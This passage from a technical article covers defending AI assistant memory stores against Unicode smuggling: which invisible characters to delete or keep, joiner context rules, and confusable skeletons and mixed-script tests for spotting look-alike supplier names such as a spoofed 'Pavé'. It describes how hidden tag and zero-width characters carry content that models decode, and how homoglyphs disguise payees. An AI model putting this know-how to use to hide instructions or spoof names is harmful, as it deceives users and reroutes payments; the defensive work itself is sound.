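
| Rule | What it misses | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every default-ignorable character | control codes, private-use characters, the blank braille pattern | joiners in Persian and Indian languages, three national flags, unusual forms of Chinese characters |
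| Delete every format character (category Cf) | variation selectors, the combining grapheme joiner, Hangul fillers, unassigned code points in the tag range | the same joiners and flags, and some visible signs |
| Delete listed ranges | everything not on the list | every legitimate use of the listed characters |
| Keep only an allowlist | invisible characters in a permitted category | characters newer than the software's Unicode data |

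The category rule deletes the Arabic year sign, U+0601, and leaves a bare number. The sign is a visible format character that the Unicode Consortium describes as standing before the digits of a year. The rule also deletes the three interlinear annotation characters but keeps the gloss they mark. The Consortium warns that this can even produce "an opposite meaning" and advises either keeping everything or removing the gloss together with its markers.

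Range lists are easy to get wrong. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post by Amazon security staff on the security blog of AWS, the company's cloud division, quotes an often recommended Java function for deleting tag characters. Its comparison skips the first and last characters in the range, so U+E007F, the tag that closes an emoji flag, gets through. AWS's own version corrects the limits but deletes only tag characters, so it leaves the zero-width characters that GPT-5.2 decoded in Graves's tests.

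An allowlist reverses the default, so a character that nobody thought about stays out. For identifiers such as user names, the Unicode Consortium defines one like this:

C′ = (C ∩ {Identifier_Status=Allowed}) ∪ Exception

C is the set of characters that the identifier syntax supports, and C′ is what remains. The Allowed set excludes spaces, emoji and the ² in "m²", so it would ruin a note. The same construction works for free text with a different starting set:

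K = (graphic characters − default-ignorable characters) ∪ Exception

A filter that keeps only graphic characters (letters, marks, numbers, punctuation, symbols and spaces) must also remove the invisible characters among them, because Unicode classifies the Hangul fillers as letters and the variation selectors as marks. The exceptions it keeps include the tab, the line feed, visible format characters such as the Arabic year sign, and invisible characters where the text needs them.

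An allowlist of this kind treats an emoji from a newer version of Unicode as an unassigned code point and rejects it. Replacing the emoji with U+FFFD, the replacement character, at least shows that something is missing. This is probably the best of the four rules for a general memory, if the developer works out the exceptions.

### NFKC_Casefold as a ready-made deletion

The standard already contains one operation that deletes default-ignorable characters, NFKC_Casefold. The Unicode Consortium defines it in two steps. The software replaces each character with its entry in a data file, which is empty for a default-ignorable character, and then normalizes the whole string to NFC. Two identifiers X and Y match if

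toNFKC_Casefold(NFD(X)) = toNFKC_Casefold(NFD(Y))

The data file saves work by giving the combined result of case folding and compatibility folding, since either step can produce text that needs the other. For example, compatibility folding turns the single character ㎒ (U+3392) into "MHz", which case folding then turns into "mhz".

The Pavé note comes out as "pаvé sells tile by the m2. pay within 14 days.", with the Cyrillic а still in place. In a stored copy, the losses are worse than with NFKC alone, because "5 MW" and "5 mW" both become "5 mw", although a megawatt is a billion times a milliwatt.

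The result may change between Unicode versions, even if it is used only as a comparison key. The Unicode Consortium doesn't guarantee that the set of default-ignorable characters will stay fixed, and it promises stable results only for strings made entirely of characters allowed in identifiers. Memory entries contain spaces and punctuation, so a store should rebuild its keys after a Unicode upgrade.

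### What blanket deletion damages

The Unicode Consortium's examples for the zero width non-joiner (ZWNJ, U+200C) and the zero width joiner (ZWJ, U+200D) show how much a character with no width can matter.

| Text | Code points | After deleting the joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Persian, "a letter" | `0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC` | "names of" |
| Malayalam, "eyewitness" | `0D26 0D43 0D15 0D4D 200C 0D38 0D3E 0D15 0D4D 0D37 0D3F` | an incorrect form of the word |
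| Sinhala, "Sri Lanka" | `0DC1 0DCA 200D 0DBB 0DD3 0020 0DBD 0D82 0D9A 0DCF` | an unacceptable form of "Sri" |

If an assistant deleted invisible characters before saving a Persian note about a customer's letter, it would store "names of" instead of "a letter". A model might recover the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but a keyword index would not. In the Sinhala example, the country's name is still legible without the space between its two words, but it is not acceptable without the invisible joiner.

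Emoji depend on invisible characters too. The black cat emoji is a cat, a ZWJ and a black square (U+1F408 U+200D U+2B1B), so deleting the ZWJ leaves a cat and a square. Without the variation selector U+FE0F, the red heart may appear black. The number sign keycap emoji is `#`, U+FE0F and a combining keycap, and deleting the selector can change the colour, size and position of the box. These deletions mostly affect appearance.

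The flags of England, Scotland and Wales lose their meaning. Each is a black flag, U+1F3F4, followed by tag characters that spell a region code and then by the closing tag U+E007F. England's code is "gbeng", which gives

`1F3F4 E0067 E0062 E0065 E006E E0067 E007F`

Scotland's is "gbsct" and Wales's is "gbwls". After deletion, all three are the same black flag. AWS accepts this loss, reasoning that it affects few flags and little that matters to a business. That is reasonable for a chat prompt, but a travel firm that marks its customers' destinations with these flags would lose the destination from a stored memory.

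Deleting bidirectional controls does less harm to a model than to a person, because it can change how text is displayed but not the order in which the letters are stored. Software that searches or sorts text should ignore these controls anyway. Without them, a Hebrew sentence that quotes an English product code in brackets may display with a bracket on the wrong side, and a person checking the memory could misread the code.

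Deleting an invisible character can also change a number. The fraction slash (U+2044) makes software draw the digits on either side as a fraction, and an invisible character such as the word joiner (U+2060) can separate a whole number from that fraction. Someone can therefore type 2½ as a 2, a word joiner, a 1, a fraction slash and a 2. Deleting the word joiner leaves 21⁄2, or 10.5, the same error that NFKC made in the veterinary note. Replacing an invisible character between two digits with an ordinary space is safer than deleting it.

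### Context rules for the two joiners

The Unicode Consortium excludes both joiners from identifiers by default, but UTS #39 contains three rules for systems that want to allow them. The rules accept a joiner only between characters where it normally changes what a reader sees. They apply to text in NFC, and the characters a rule matches must come from one script. A cleaner for free text can use the same rules to decide which joiners to keep.

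Rule A1 covers scripts such as Arabic, in which neighbouring letters connect. It permits a ZWNJ that breaks a connection:

`/$LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ/`

`$LJ` is a letter that can connect to the one after it, and `$RJ` is a letter that can connect to the one before it. `$T*` is any number of transparent characters, such as vowel marks, which don't affect the connection. In the Persian word for "a letter", heh can connect forwards and the following alef can connect backwards, so the rule keeps the ZWNJ between them. The Unicode Consortium's 2025 edition also allowed transparent characters after the ZWNJ, but the August 2026 edition removed that option.

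Rules A2 and B are for Indian scripts and their relatives. In these scripts a sign called a virama removes a consonant's built-in vowel, and the consonant then often merges with the next one into a combined shape, a conjunct. Rule A2 permits a ZWNJ that prevents the merger:

`/$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L/`

`$L` is a letter, `$V` a virama, `$M` a nonspacing mark and `$M₁` a nonspacing mark with a nonzero combining class. The pattern requires a letter, a virama, the ZWNJ and another letter, in that order, with marks allowed in between. The Malayalam word for eyewitness matches because it contains the letter ka, a virama, a ZWNJ and the letter sa.

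Rule B permits a ZWJ after a virama, where it asks for a particular joined shape:

`/$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)/`

`$D` is a dependent vowel (a vowel sign that attaches to a consonant), and `(?!$D)` means that none may come next. In "Sri Lanka", the ZWJ comes after the letter sha and a virama and before the letter ra, so it passes.

These rules would remove the zero width characters that matter most in the building firm's case. No rule allows a ZWNJ between the Latin letters of "password", because Latin letters have no viramas and do not connect in Unicode's data. But the rules leave some confusable text in Tamil, which the Consortium says needs a joiner in only one specific case. Rule A2 accepts a ZWNJ after any Tamil virama between two letters. In most of those places the word looks the same with or without it, so two notes could contain the same visible Tamil name and fail to match. A stricter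 cleaner keeps the joiner in the one Tamil sequence that needs it and deletes the rest.

They also delete joiners that some writers need. Rule B would break up the black cat emoji because no emoji contains a virama, so a cleaner needs a separate list of permitted emoji sequences. Bengali writers normally put a ZWJ before the virama in their loanword for "rally", but rule B requires it after the virama. The Consortium says that a joiner before a virama can make a visible difference in some scripts, but that its importance for identifiers is unclear. In ordinary Bengali prose, the joiner is important enough to keep.

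The patterns were designed for identifiers that had already lost every other invisible character, so applying them to free text takes some care. Transparent characters include most format characters, so `$T*` in rule A1 also matches a run of tag characters. `$M*` in the other two rules matches variation selectors. A cleaner that keeps everything a pattern matches would keep those too. It should remove the other unwanted characters first, then use the patterns only to decide whether to keep the joiner.

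If a typing error leaves two ZWNJs in the Persian word, rule A1 rejects both because neither has a letter on each side. Reducing a run of identical joiners to one before the test lets the remaining ZWNJ pass. These checks take little time because joiners are rare. Some libraries instead offer the looser joiner checks for internet domain names, which accept a joiner after a single virama without checking for a real conjunct around it.

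### Deciding about the other characters

The proposal by Freytag and colleagues for Unicode 18.0 gives eight tests for a misplaced default-ignorable character. Some concern selectors, tag characters and doubled joiners. The others identify these as misplaced:

- a Hangul filler that has no real Hangul character beside it
- a musical beginning or ending control away from musical symbols
- a shorthand control away from the Duployan shorthand script
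- a combining grapheme joiner that is not between letters or combining marks
- any unassigned or deprecated default-ignorable character

A cleaner can delete any character that fails these tests, but passing them is weak evidence that a character belongs in the text. A single zero width space inside "password" passes. So does one variation selector after almost any letter, because a selector after a suitable character counts as a variation sequence even when Unicode gives that pair no meaning.

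A stricter rule is to keep a variation selector only if it and the character before it form a pair in one of three lists that the Unicode Consortium maintains, for standardized, emoji and ideographic variation sequences. All other pairs look the same as the character alone. The third list protects unusual forms of Chinese characters in family names. The lists grow, so a filter using an old copy will reject some new pairs, and a store that holds many Chinese or Japanese names should update its copies regularly.

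For tag characters, the simplest safe rule is to keep the complete sequences for the three flags and delete every other tag character. The proposal would accept any valid emoji tag sequence, a larger set than most stores will need.

Normalization swaps the Hebrew vowel marks patah and hiriq when patah comes first, unless a combining grapheme joiner separates them. Keeping the joiner between combining marks preserves their order, and deleting it elsewhere mainly affects how words are sorted in a few languages.

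The zero width space is harder to handle because a search tokenizer may need it to find words in Thai, Khmer or Burmese, while it has almost no purpose in English. A cleaner can keep it between letters of the scripts that use it and delete it everywhere else, which rejoins a word like "password" if a zero width space has split it.

Nine of the twelve bidirectional controls work in pairs, where one character starts an effect and another ends it. Cutting a document into passages can separate the pair. If the ending character is lost, the effect lasts until the end of the paragraph and can reorder the text in between. The other three, U+061C, U+200E and U+200F, are single marks with no lasting effect.

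It seems best to keep the three directional marks in Arabic and Hebrew text and delete the nine paired directional controls from the stored copy. An application can then put a fresh pair of isolating controls around each entry when it shows the memory on screen. Deleting the stored controls also prevents a stray closing control inside an entry from ending that isolation early. However, an Arabic sentence with several English phrases may still display in the wrong order. A firm that works mainly in Arabic or Hebrew may therefore prefer to keep isolating controls that come in complete pairs.

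### A published model for free text: the name in an email address

Most of UTS #39 concerns identifiers, which are much more restricted than notes, but it also covers the display names in email addresses, which are closer to free text. In `"Pavé Tiles" <orders@pave.example>`, the display name is the part in quotation marks, and UTS #39 sets separate conditions for it and for the part before the @ sign.

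The display name must be in NFC. The only bidirectional controls it may contain are the three single marks, because the others could reorder characters outside the quotation marks. It must not have more than four nonspacing marks, or two identical ones, in a row. It may mix scripts and include symbols and emoji.

These rules suit a memory entry well. NFC keeps the exponent in 10⁵, and the rules allow a Greek letter or a Russian name in an English note. The limit on marks stops stacked accents from spilling over neighbouring lines. The ban on paired bidirectional controls protects the text around the entry, which in an assistant may be a list of other memories.

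But none of the profile's conditions exclude tag characters or zero-width characters. A display name followed by 40 tag characters satisfies every condition, as does "Pavé" with a zero width space in it. The profile does restrict variation selectors somewhat, because Unicode classifies them as nonspacing marks. Its limit on marks rejects a run of five selectors or two identical ones, but accepts four different ones.

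The part of an email address before the @ sign has much stricter rules. It must be in NFKC, and its non-ASCII characters must come from the Allowed set, which excludes every default-ignorable character. These rules would also exclude most of what people write in notes. A memory store can instead use the display-name conditions for free text and close their gap by adding the context rules for invisible characters.

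The rule against identical marks also has a small gap. If someone types an e with two acute accents, NFC combines the first accent with the letter, leaving only one separate mark for the check to count.

### Why deletion has to work on code points

Java and JavaScript store strings in UTF-16, which divides text into 16-bit units. A code point above U+FFFF takes two units, called a high surrogate and a low surrogate. All the tag characters and most of the variation selectors are above U+FFFF.

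A filter that examines one 16-bit unit at a time misses characters such as U+E0041, because their values don't fit in one unit. If the developer lists surrogates to delete instead, the filter may delete half of a legitimate character. The tag characters share their high surrogate with 240 variation selectors, including those that preserve unusual character forms in Chinese names.

Reading whole code points solves this for well-formed text. AWS describes how deletion can still fail when the text contains unpaired surrogates. If an unpaired high surrogate comes before a tag character and an unpaired low surrogate comes after it, deleting the tag character joins the surrogates, which can form a new tag character. A function that makes only one pass will then leave that new character in the text.

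AWS's solution also deletes stray surrogates and repeats the process until the text stops changing. Java applications don't need this repetition, as AWS claims they do, if they first replace every stray surrogate with U+FFFD. Deleting whole code points from the resulting well-formed text cannot create new stray surrogates. Replacement also leaves a visible sign of the damage.

That agrees with advice on other kinds of invalid text. A comment submitted to the Unicode Consortium warns against silently dropping ill-formed sequences, because the text on either side can join and take on a new meaning. The Consortium gives the same reason for replacing noncharacters, 66 code points permanently reserved for internal use, and cites its report UTR #36. The Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice says that nobody has maintained UTR #36 since 2014 and that its recommendations may conflict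 with newer standards. The advice on noncharacters also appears in the current core standard, so developers need not rely on the old report for it.

Developers should test AWS's sample code before using it:

- The Java function converts each code point to a 16-bit value before checking whether it is a surrogate. Java's conversion keeps only the lower 16 bits, so the function should also delete valid characters such as U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, and U+1D800, a symbol for writing sign languages.
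- The Python function contains a Java-style comment, which Python rejects as a syntax error. The logic is sound once the comment is gone, because Python strings consist of code points.
- AWS also suggests a filter in its Bedrock service that blocks messages about a described topic. One set of sample phrases is meant to show tag characters as surrogate pairs, but all five pairs decode to variation selectors between U+E0120 and U+E017F.

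The Bedrock filter blocks or reports a message but does not clean it. AWS warns that the filter may also block harmless messages. Checking for a range of code points has a definite answer, so ordinary code suits this better than a filter that judges topics.

### Rules by class

Whatever the cleaner does with a character, it should record the code point and position, because 40 deleted tag characters are a good reason for someone to look at the source page. In the Pavé note, the rules below delete the 40 tag characters and the zero width space. They leave the supplier's name as U+0050 U+0430 U+0076 U+00E9, in which U+0430 is a Cyrillic letter. A store for one language can use stricter rules, and a library of musical scores or ancient texts needs more exceptions.

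| Class | Action | Condition or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | keep in context | only in the complete flag sequences for England, Scotland and Wales |
| Zero width non-joiner, U+200C | keep in context | where rule A1 or A2 accepts it, with a tighter rule for Tamil |
| Zero width joiner, U+200D | keep in context | where rule B accepts it, in listed emoji sequences, and before a virama in Bengali |
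| Zero width space, U+200B | keep in context | between letters of scripts that use it to mark breaks, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Word joiner, U+FEFF, soft hyphen | delete | put a space between digits |
| Paired bidirectional controls | delete | add isolating controls on display |
| Single bidirectional marks | keep in context | in entries that contain right-to-left text |
| Variation selectors | keep in context | when the pair is in one of the three lists |
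| Combining grapheme joiner | keep in context | between combining marks |
| Hangul fillers | keep in context | beside a real Hangul character |
| Invisible mathematical operators, deprecated format characters | delete | put a space between digits |
| Interlinear annotation characters | delete | remove the gloss with its markers |
| Control codes | delete | keep the tab and line breaks, and leave U+FFFD for the others |
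| Stray surrogates, noncharacters, private-use characters | delete | leave U+FFFD in their place |
| Blank braille pattern | keep in context | among other braille characters |
| Visible format characters, such as the Arabic year sign | keep | |
| Special spaces | keep | the search key can fold them |

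## Comparing look-alike text with confusable skeletons

After the invisible characters are removed, the supplier's name in the Pavé note still has a Cyrillic а after the P. A rule about individual characters cannot fix this, because the same letter is ordinary in a Russian note. To detect the problem, a program has to compare the name with the real Pavé in the firm's list of suppliers. It can use skeletons to find that the two names look the same even though their code points differ.

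### The table and the four steps

The confusables table, confusables.txt, has a line for each character that resembles another:

`0441 ; 0063 ; MA # ( с → c )`

The first field is the character to look up, here the Cyrillic с. The second is its prototype, here the Latin c. The third field is obsolete, and everything after the `#` is a comment. A prototype can have several characters. For example, the ligature œ maps to an o followed by an e. A character with no line in the file is its own prototype. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts about 6,565 mapped characters.

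In version 18.0 of UTS #39, dated August 2026, the Unicode Consortium defines the basic skeleton in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Here is "paypal" beside a version with a Cyrillic а in two places and a zero width space in the middle:

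| Stage | Plain "paypal" | Disguised "paypal" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | `0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C` | `0070 0430 0079 200B 0070 0430 006C` |
| After NFD | unchanged | unchanged |
| After deletion | unchanged | `0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C` |
| After replacement | unchanged | `0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C` |
| After the second NFD | unchanged | unchanged |

The two strings end with the same six code points, so they are confusable.

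The first conversion to NFD matters for names with accents. Each line of the table maps a single code point, but é can be one code point or two. NFD splits the single-code-point form, so the letter and the accent are always looked up separately. The typed Pavé and the one from the web page therefore both end as U+0050 U+0061 U+0076 U+0065 U+0301. The second conversion is necessary because a prototype may itself decompose under NFD, or may leave combining marks in the wrong order.

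Each character needs only one lookup in the table. The Coptic letter ⲥ resembles the Greek letter ϲ, which resembles the Latin c, and the table maps the Coptic letter directly to c. Computing the skeleton of a skeleton therefore changes nothing. Versions of the table before 7.0 did not always work this way, so they can give inconsistent results.

### Text that runs in two directions

Those four steps use the stored order of the characters, but a reader may see a different order if the string contains Hebrew or Arabic letters. For example, a part number stored as B, 7, alef (a Hebrew letter) and another stored as B, alef, 7 both appear as B, 7, alef on a left-to-right page. A comparison in stored order would miss the match.

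The bidirectional skeleton therefore adds three steps before the basic four. First, the software puts the characters in display order with the same Unicode algorithm that browsers and word processors use. It then moves combining marks back behind their letters, because reversing the order of Hebrew letters leaves the marks in front. Finally, it replaces any character that a screen would show mirrored with its mirror image, such as a > that appears as a <.

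The Unicode Consortium works through two strings that look alike on a left-to-right page. Shin is a Hebrew letter, and the sin dot and holam are marks that go with it:

| Stage | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored order | Latin A, digit 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, shin, holam, `>`, digit 1 |
| Display order | Latin A, digit 1, `<`, sin dot, shin | Greek Alpha, digit 1, `>`, holam, shin |
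| Marks behind letters | Latin A, digit 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, digit 1, `>`, shin, holam |
| Mirrored characters swapped | unchanged | Greek Alpha, digit 1, `<`, shin, holam |
| Basic skeleton | Latin A, small l, `<`, shin, dot above | Latin A, small l, `<`, shin, dot above |

The digit 1 has become a small letter l in both results. Reordering has to come first because this replacement could change the display order. A digit's position depends partly on the letters around it, whereas an l always runs from left to right.

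The result depends on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. On a right-to-left page, the two strings in the table look different, and so do the two part numbers. Software can compute the skeleton for left-to-right text, for right-to-left text, or for the direction set by the first strongly directional character. An assistant that lists its memories in a Hebrew interface should use the right-to-left version. In UTS #39, "skeleton" alone means the left-to-right version.

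The reordering takes extra computation, and the Consortium permits skipping it when text is compared left to right and has no character from the two right-to-left classes, which cover Hebrew and Arabic letters. The basic skeleton is supposed to give the same answer in that case. Untrusted text seems to need another condition, because the override U+202E belongs to neither class yet reverses the on-screen order of the Latin letters after it. A program should delete the paired bidirectional controls, or at least check for them, before it skips the reordering.

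### Which implementations delete invisible characters

The deletion step is fairly recent. The modifications listed in an April 2023 Unicode Consortium draft of UTS #39 for Unicode 15.1 include a new definition of confusability that takes default-ignorable code points into account. The same revision added the bidirectional comparison. Code written from an earlier edition may do neither, even if its documentation correctly says it implements UTS #39.

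Many operating systems and browsers use the library ICU (International Components for Unicode), and the source of Google's Fuchsia operating system includes an older copy of its code. The skeleton function in that copy converts text to NFD, looks up each character's replacement, and converts the result to NFD again. It keeps zero width spaces, so "paypal" with one inside has a seven-character skeleton that doesn't match the skeleton of plain "paypal".

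That older code also has a test called `USPOOF_INVISIBLE`, which only reports a combining mark that occurs twice in the same run of marks, such as two acute accents on one letter, where the second may be impossible to see. It does not report a single zero width space. A separate test for permitted characters can catch the space, but only if the developer supplies a set that excludes it.

ICU (2023) moved to Unicode 15.1 with version 74, released that October. Its release notes list a new function that accounts for text direction in skeletons, but they do not mention deleting invisible characters. A developer can check whether an installed version deletes them by using it to compare "paypal" with a copy that contains a zero width space. The Rust library in Docs.rs' *intl 0.3.0* includes this comparison in its documentation. The library deletes default-ignorable characters before NFD instead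 of after it, which can matter only in rare strings where an invisible character separates two combining marks.

paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, surveyed about a dozen systems and found that some apply the table without any skeleton algorithm. The Python library `confusable_homoglyphs` looks up each character of the raw text. The sign-up package django-registration relies on that library to check user names and email addresses. A raw lookup can report a Cyrillic а, but a zero width space has no look-alike to report.

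| Implementation | Normalization | Deletes default-ignorable characters | Uses display order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTS #39, version 18.0 | NFD before and after | yes | yes |
| Older ICU code in Fuchsia | NFD before and after | no | no |
| ICU 74 and later | NFD | needs a test | in a separate function |
| `intl` 0.3.0 for Rust | NFD before and after | yes, before NFD | no |
| `confusable_homoglyphs` for Python | none | no | no |

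Some of the other systems differ on purpose. The Rust compiler normalizes names in code to NFC, because mathematicians want to keep symbols that NFKC would merge, and then compares skeletons. The chat server Ergo leaves out the table's mapping from m to rn, which causes too many false matches. Firefox limits which scripts may appear together in a domain name and does not compute skeletons. A reviewer who reads that a product "checks for confusables" should therefore ask for its results on test strings.

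### Why the skeleton cannot be the stored copy

A developer who learns that the current algorithm deletes tag characters and zero-width characters might want to save its output and skip the separate cleaning step. Here is what the table does to two clean entries:

| Entry | Skeleton |
|---|---|
| Invoice 1010: pay 100 euros a month. | lnvoice lOlO: pay lOO euros a rnonth. |
| Сахар у Егора. | Caxap y Eropa. |

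In the English entry, the capital I and all three ones have become small l, the zeros have become capital O, and the m has become rn. The amount no longer contains any digits. Software cannot reverse the change, because "B10" and "BIO" have the same skeleton, as do "modem" and "modern".

The Russian sentence means "Yegor has the sugar". Every letter in it has a Latin look-alike, so the skeleton is entirely Latin and means nothing in Russian. A model might mistake "Eropa" for the Indonesian word for Europe, and a search for "сахар" in the skeleton will find nothing. Letters such as ж have no Latin look-alike and stay as they are, so a longer sentence would mix two alphabets.

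Replacing text with its skeleton does more damage than NFKC, which changes only variant characters and leaves ordinary Russian and ordinary digits alone. The Unicode Consortium rules out this use even for names, where losing an exponent would hardly matter, saying the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

The 2026 edition allows software to save the skeleton as a comparison key beside the NFC text if it recomputes the skeletons whenever it moves to a new version of Unicode. The 2023 draft described skeletons as unsuitable for display, storage or transmission. The table can change between versions, so a character that maps to one prototype today may map to another later. Two systems can therefore exchange skeletons only if both use the same version.

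The documentation for ICU's *SpoofChecker* is stricter and recommends computing skeletons whenever a program needs them instead of relying on a permanent database. This is easy for a firm with a few hundred suppliers, but a service with millions of contacts probably needs an index. Each saved key should then be stored with the Unicode version used to produce it. Rebuilding the index loses nothing because the service still has the NFC copy.

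### Where NFKC and the table disagree

A store may already have an NFKC comparison key, and a developer may want to compute the skeleton from that key. NFKC replaces a character with its plain form and the table replaces it with a look-alike, and paultendo found 31 characters for which these differ. The comparison used Unicode 16.0 data and ignored case:

| Characters | Number | Prototype in the table | Result of NFKC |
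|---|---|---|---|
| Long s, ſ | 1 | f | s |
| Styled capital I, such as 𝐈 | 16 | l | I |
| Styled zero, such as 𝟎 | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled one, such as 𝟏 | 7 | l | 1 |

The long s (ſ), common in eighteenth-century printing, looks like an f but is an s, so it is reasonable for the skeleton to map it to f and for NFKC to map it to s. The user name "ſteve" has the skeleton "fteve", which does not match the skeleton of "steve". If the software applies NFKC first, the name becomes "steve" and the skeletons match.

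paultendo's first post treated the 31 entries as errors for any system that normalizes before checking. The later post withdraws this, since the entries correctly record what the characters look like, and UTS #39 uses NFD, which leaves these characters unchanged.

For a memory store, the disagreement matters for only one of the 31 characters, the long s, as long as nothing changes the case between NFKC and the skeleton step. The long s is the only one whose skeleton depends on whether NFKC ran first. Plain I, 0 and 1 have the same prototypes as their styled versions, so a bold 𝟏 becomes l whether the software looks it up directly or NFKC first turns it into 1.

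Changing the case before computing the skeleton does more harm. "PayPaI", which ends in a capital I, has the skeleton "PayPal", an exact match for the real name. Converting it to lower case first gives "paypai", which no longer matches. Ergo therefore computes the skeleton first and ignores case afterwards. With that order, though, "INVOICE" becomes "lnvolce" and doesn't match "invoice". A program that needs to ignore case can compute both versions and report a match in either.

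The table also has to fit the normalization. paultendo's library includes a reduced table of 613 entries for text already in NFKC and a full table of about 1,400 for everything else. Both cover only characters that resemble a single Latin letter or digit. Using the reduced table on NFC text would miss hundreds of characters, including bold and full-width letters, because it omits characters that NFKC converts. Eight of the reduced table's entries are small capitals that paultendo added by hand because confusables.txt lacks them. A deny-list may therefore still miss a word written in phonetic small capitals, even after NFKC and the standard table are applied.

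### Missed matches and false matches

Each line in the table starts with a single code point, so the table can record that m resembles the two letters rn, but not that one sequence resembles another. The Unicode Consortium gives a Tamil example. The word *shri* can start with the letter sha (U+0BB6) or sa (U+0BB8), followed by the same three characters. The two spellings look identical on some very common platforms, but the table does not link them because the two letters are normally quite distinct.

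The table also depends on fonts. Contributors ran programs over many fonts to find characters with identical shapes, and volunteers and native speakers supplied more lists. The Consortium then dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes in the fonts it considered, mainly those used in the interfaces of major operating systems. An assistant that displays memories in an unusual font may show look-alikes that the table omits. In a font that draws I, l and 1 distinctly, readers can tell apart some characters that the table matches.

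The table best covers characters that the Consortium allows in identifiers, because its compilers focused mainly on domain names and user names. They gave less attention to scripts in limited use, and the Consortium acknowledges that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need more work. Finding no match between two Khmer names is therefore weaker evidence that they look different than finding no match between two English names.

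Skeletons also wrongly match some text that people can tell apart, partly because the Consortium simplified the look-alike relation by making it transitive. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X and Z count as look-alikes even when they are easy to tell apart. The Turkish dotless ı and the ordinary i share a prototype because they look the same under an accent, so the Turkish words *adı* ("its name") and *adi* ("ordinary") have the same skeleton. The Consortium considered scoring how close two characters are, which might avoid this, but judged that it would need much more computation and better data.

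Most of the false matches a bilingual user would meet are between Latin and Cyrillic. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop", and the Russian name "Сара" (Sara) has the same skeleton as the surname "Capa". The Consortium warns that a search for any look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate words in both alphabets, so a program should compare a name only with particular names that matter.

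Skeletons also match only when the whole strings look alike. "Pavé Tiles", "Pavee" and "Pavé-billing" would all have different skeletons from "Pavé", although a hurried bookkeeper might accept any of them.

### Testing for mixed scripts and mixed digits

A skeleton comparison requires a known name to compare with. If the building firm has never dealt with Pavé, it has no genuine entry that the page's version could match. A mixed-script test can still flag the page's version, because it needs only that name.

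Unicode records the scripts in which each character normally occurs. The test checks whether all the characters in a string share at least one script. If they don't, the string is mixed-script. Digits, punctuation and other characters common to many scripts are compatible with every script, so they never make a string mixed. The page's version of Pavé is mixed-script because no script contains both its Latin P and its Cyrillic а.

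Some languages mix scripts in ordinary writing, so the Consortium adds sets for whole writing systems. The Japanese set includes Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries, so a normal Japanese word that mixes them counts as single-script. The 2026 edition also has a set for Traditional Chinese with Latin letters, which the 2023 draft lacked, so "卡拉OK", the Chinese word for karaoke, now counts as single-script too. It is still mixed under older rules and in the `intl` library.

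The Consortium's own examples show how this test and the skeleton cover for each other:

| String | What it contains | Script test | Same skeleton as "Circle"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin letters | single-script | yes |
| Сirсlе | Latin and Cyrillic letters | mixed-script | yes |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic letters | single-script | yes |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit 1 | single-script | yes |
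| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | a Latin letter and mathematical letters | single-script | yes |

Only one of the four imitations fails the script test. The all-Cyrillic one passes because it uses only one script, and the others pass because digits and mathematical letters are common to every script. The test also ignores tag characters and zero-width characters for the same reason, so it can't replace deleting them.

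For free text, the test makes sense only word by word, since an English note can contain a Russian name. Even then, it flags some legitimate words. "kΩ", the usual abbreviation for kiloohm, combines a Latin letter with a Greek one, so the test would flag nearly every page in a store of electrical data sheets. The Consortium mentions "Teχ" and "Toys-Я-Us" as other deliberate mixtures.

UTS #39 defines levels of strictness for names. The "moderately restrictive" level accepts Latin mixed with one other widely used script, but not with Cyrillic or Greek, which have the most letters in common with Latin. In the sample code for ICU's *SpoofChecker*, "paypal" with Cyrillic letters fails the check at this level, which doesn't need a list of known names.

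Digits need a separate test because many scripts have their own, and Unicode encodes each set as separate characters. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8. If a payment term reads "৪0 days", a person sees 80, but a program that converts the characters to a number may get 40. NFKC does not change the Bengali digit.

The mixed-number test subtracts each digit's value from its code point to get the zero of that digit set, then counts the different zeros. "৪0" has two, U+09E6 and U+0030, so the number is mixed. The Consortium's sample Java code stops with an error at characters such as ² and ½, because they are not decimal digits and should not appear in identifiers, so it would fail at "m²" in the Pavé note. A memory filter should skip such characters. It should also test each number separately, because an Arabic note may give a price in Arabic digits and a phone number in European ones.

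### Which memory fields to compare

Skeletons suit short fields that hold names the firm can check against a trusted list. Payee names are the clearest case. When the assistant proposes to remember a supplier, the software compares the skeleton of the name with those of approved suppliers. If two skeletons match but the NFC texts differ, the software holds the entry back. The `intl` library's comparison function works this way, except that it compares the texts as given, so a store should convert both names to NFC first. Otherwise, two equivalent spellings of é would set off a warning.

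The software should not correct the name automatically. If it replaced the page's Pavé with the genuine spelling, the stranger's bank details would be saved under the real supplier's name, and the mismatch that could have warned the bookkeeper would be gone. It is safer to show a person both names, with the unusual code point marked.

The method also works on domain names, but the software must first decode any written in Punycode, the ASCII encoding that web addresses often use for non-ASCII domains. Punycode starts with `xn--`. The software can also check whether a domain's name and ending use the same script. The Consortium considers "circle.com" normal, and also the Cyrillic "сігсӀе.рф", which has Russia's Cyrillic ending. The same Cyrillic name followed by ".com" deserves a warning, though many legitimate sites mix scripts this way.

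Contacts are harder because a user may well know both a Сара and a Capa. When two names match, the software should ask the user whether they belong to the same person and remember the answer. Comparing email addresses as well as names would settle many of these cases.

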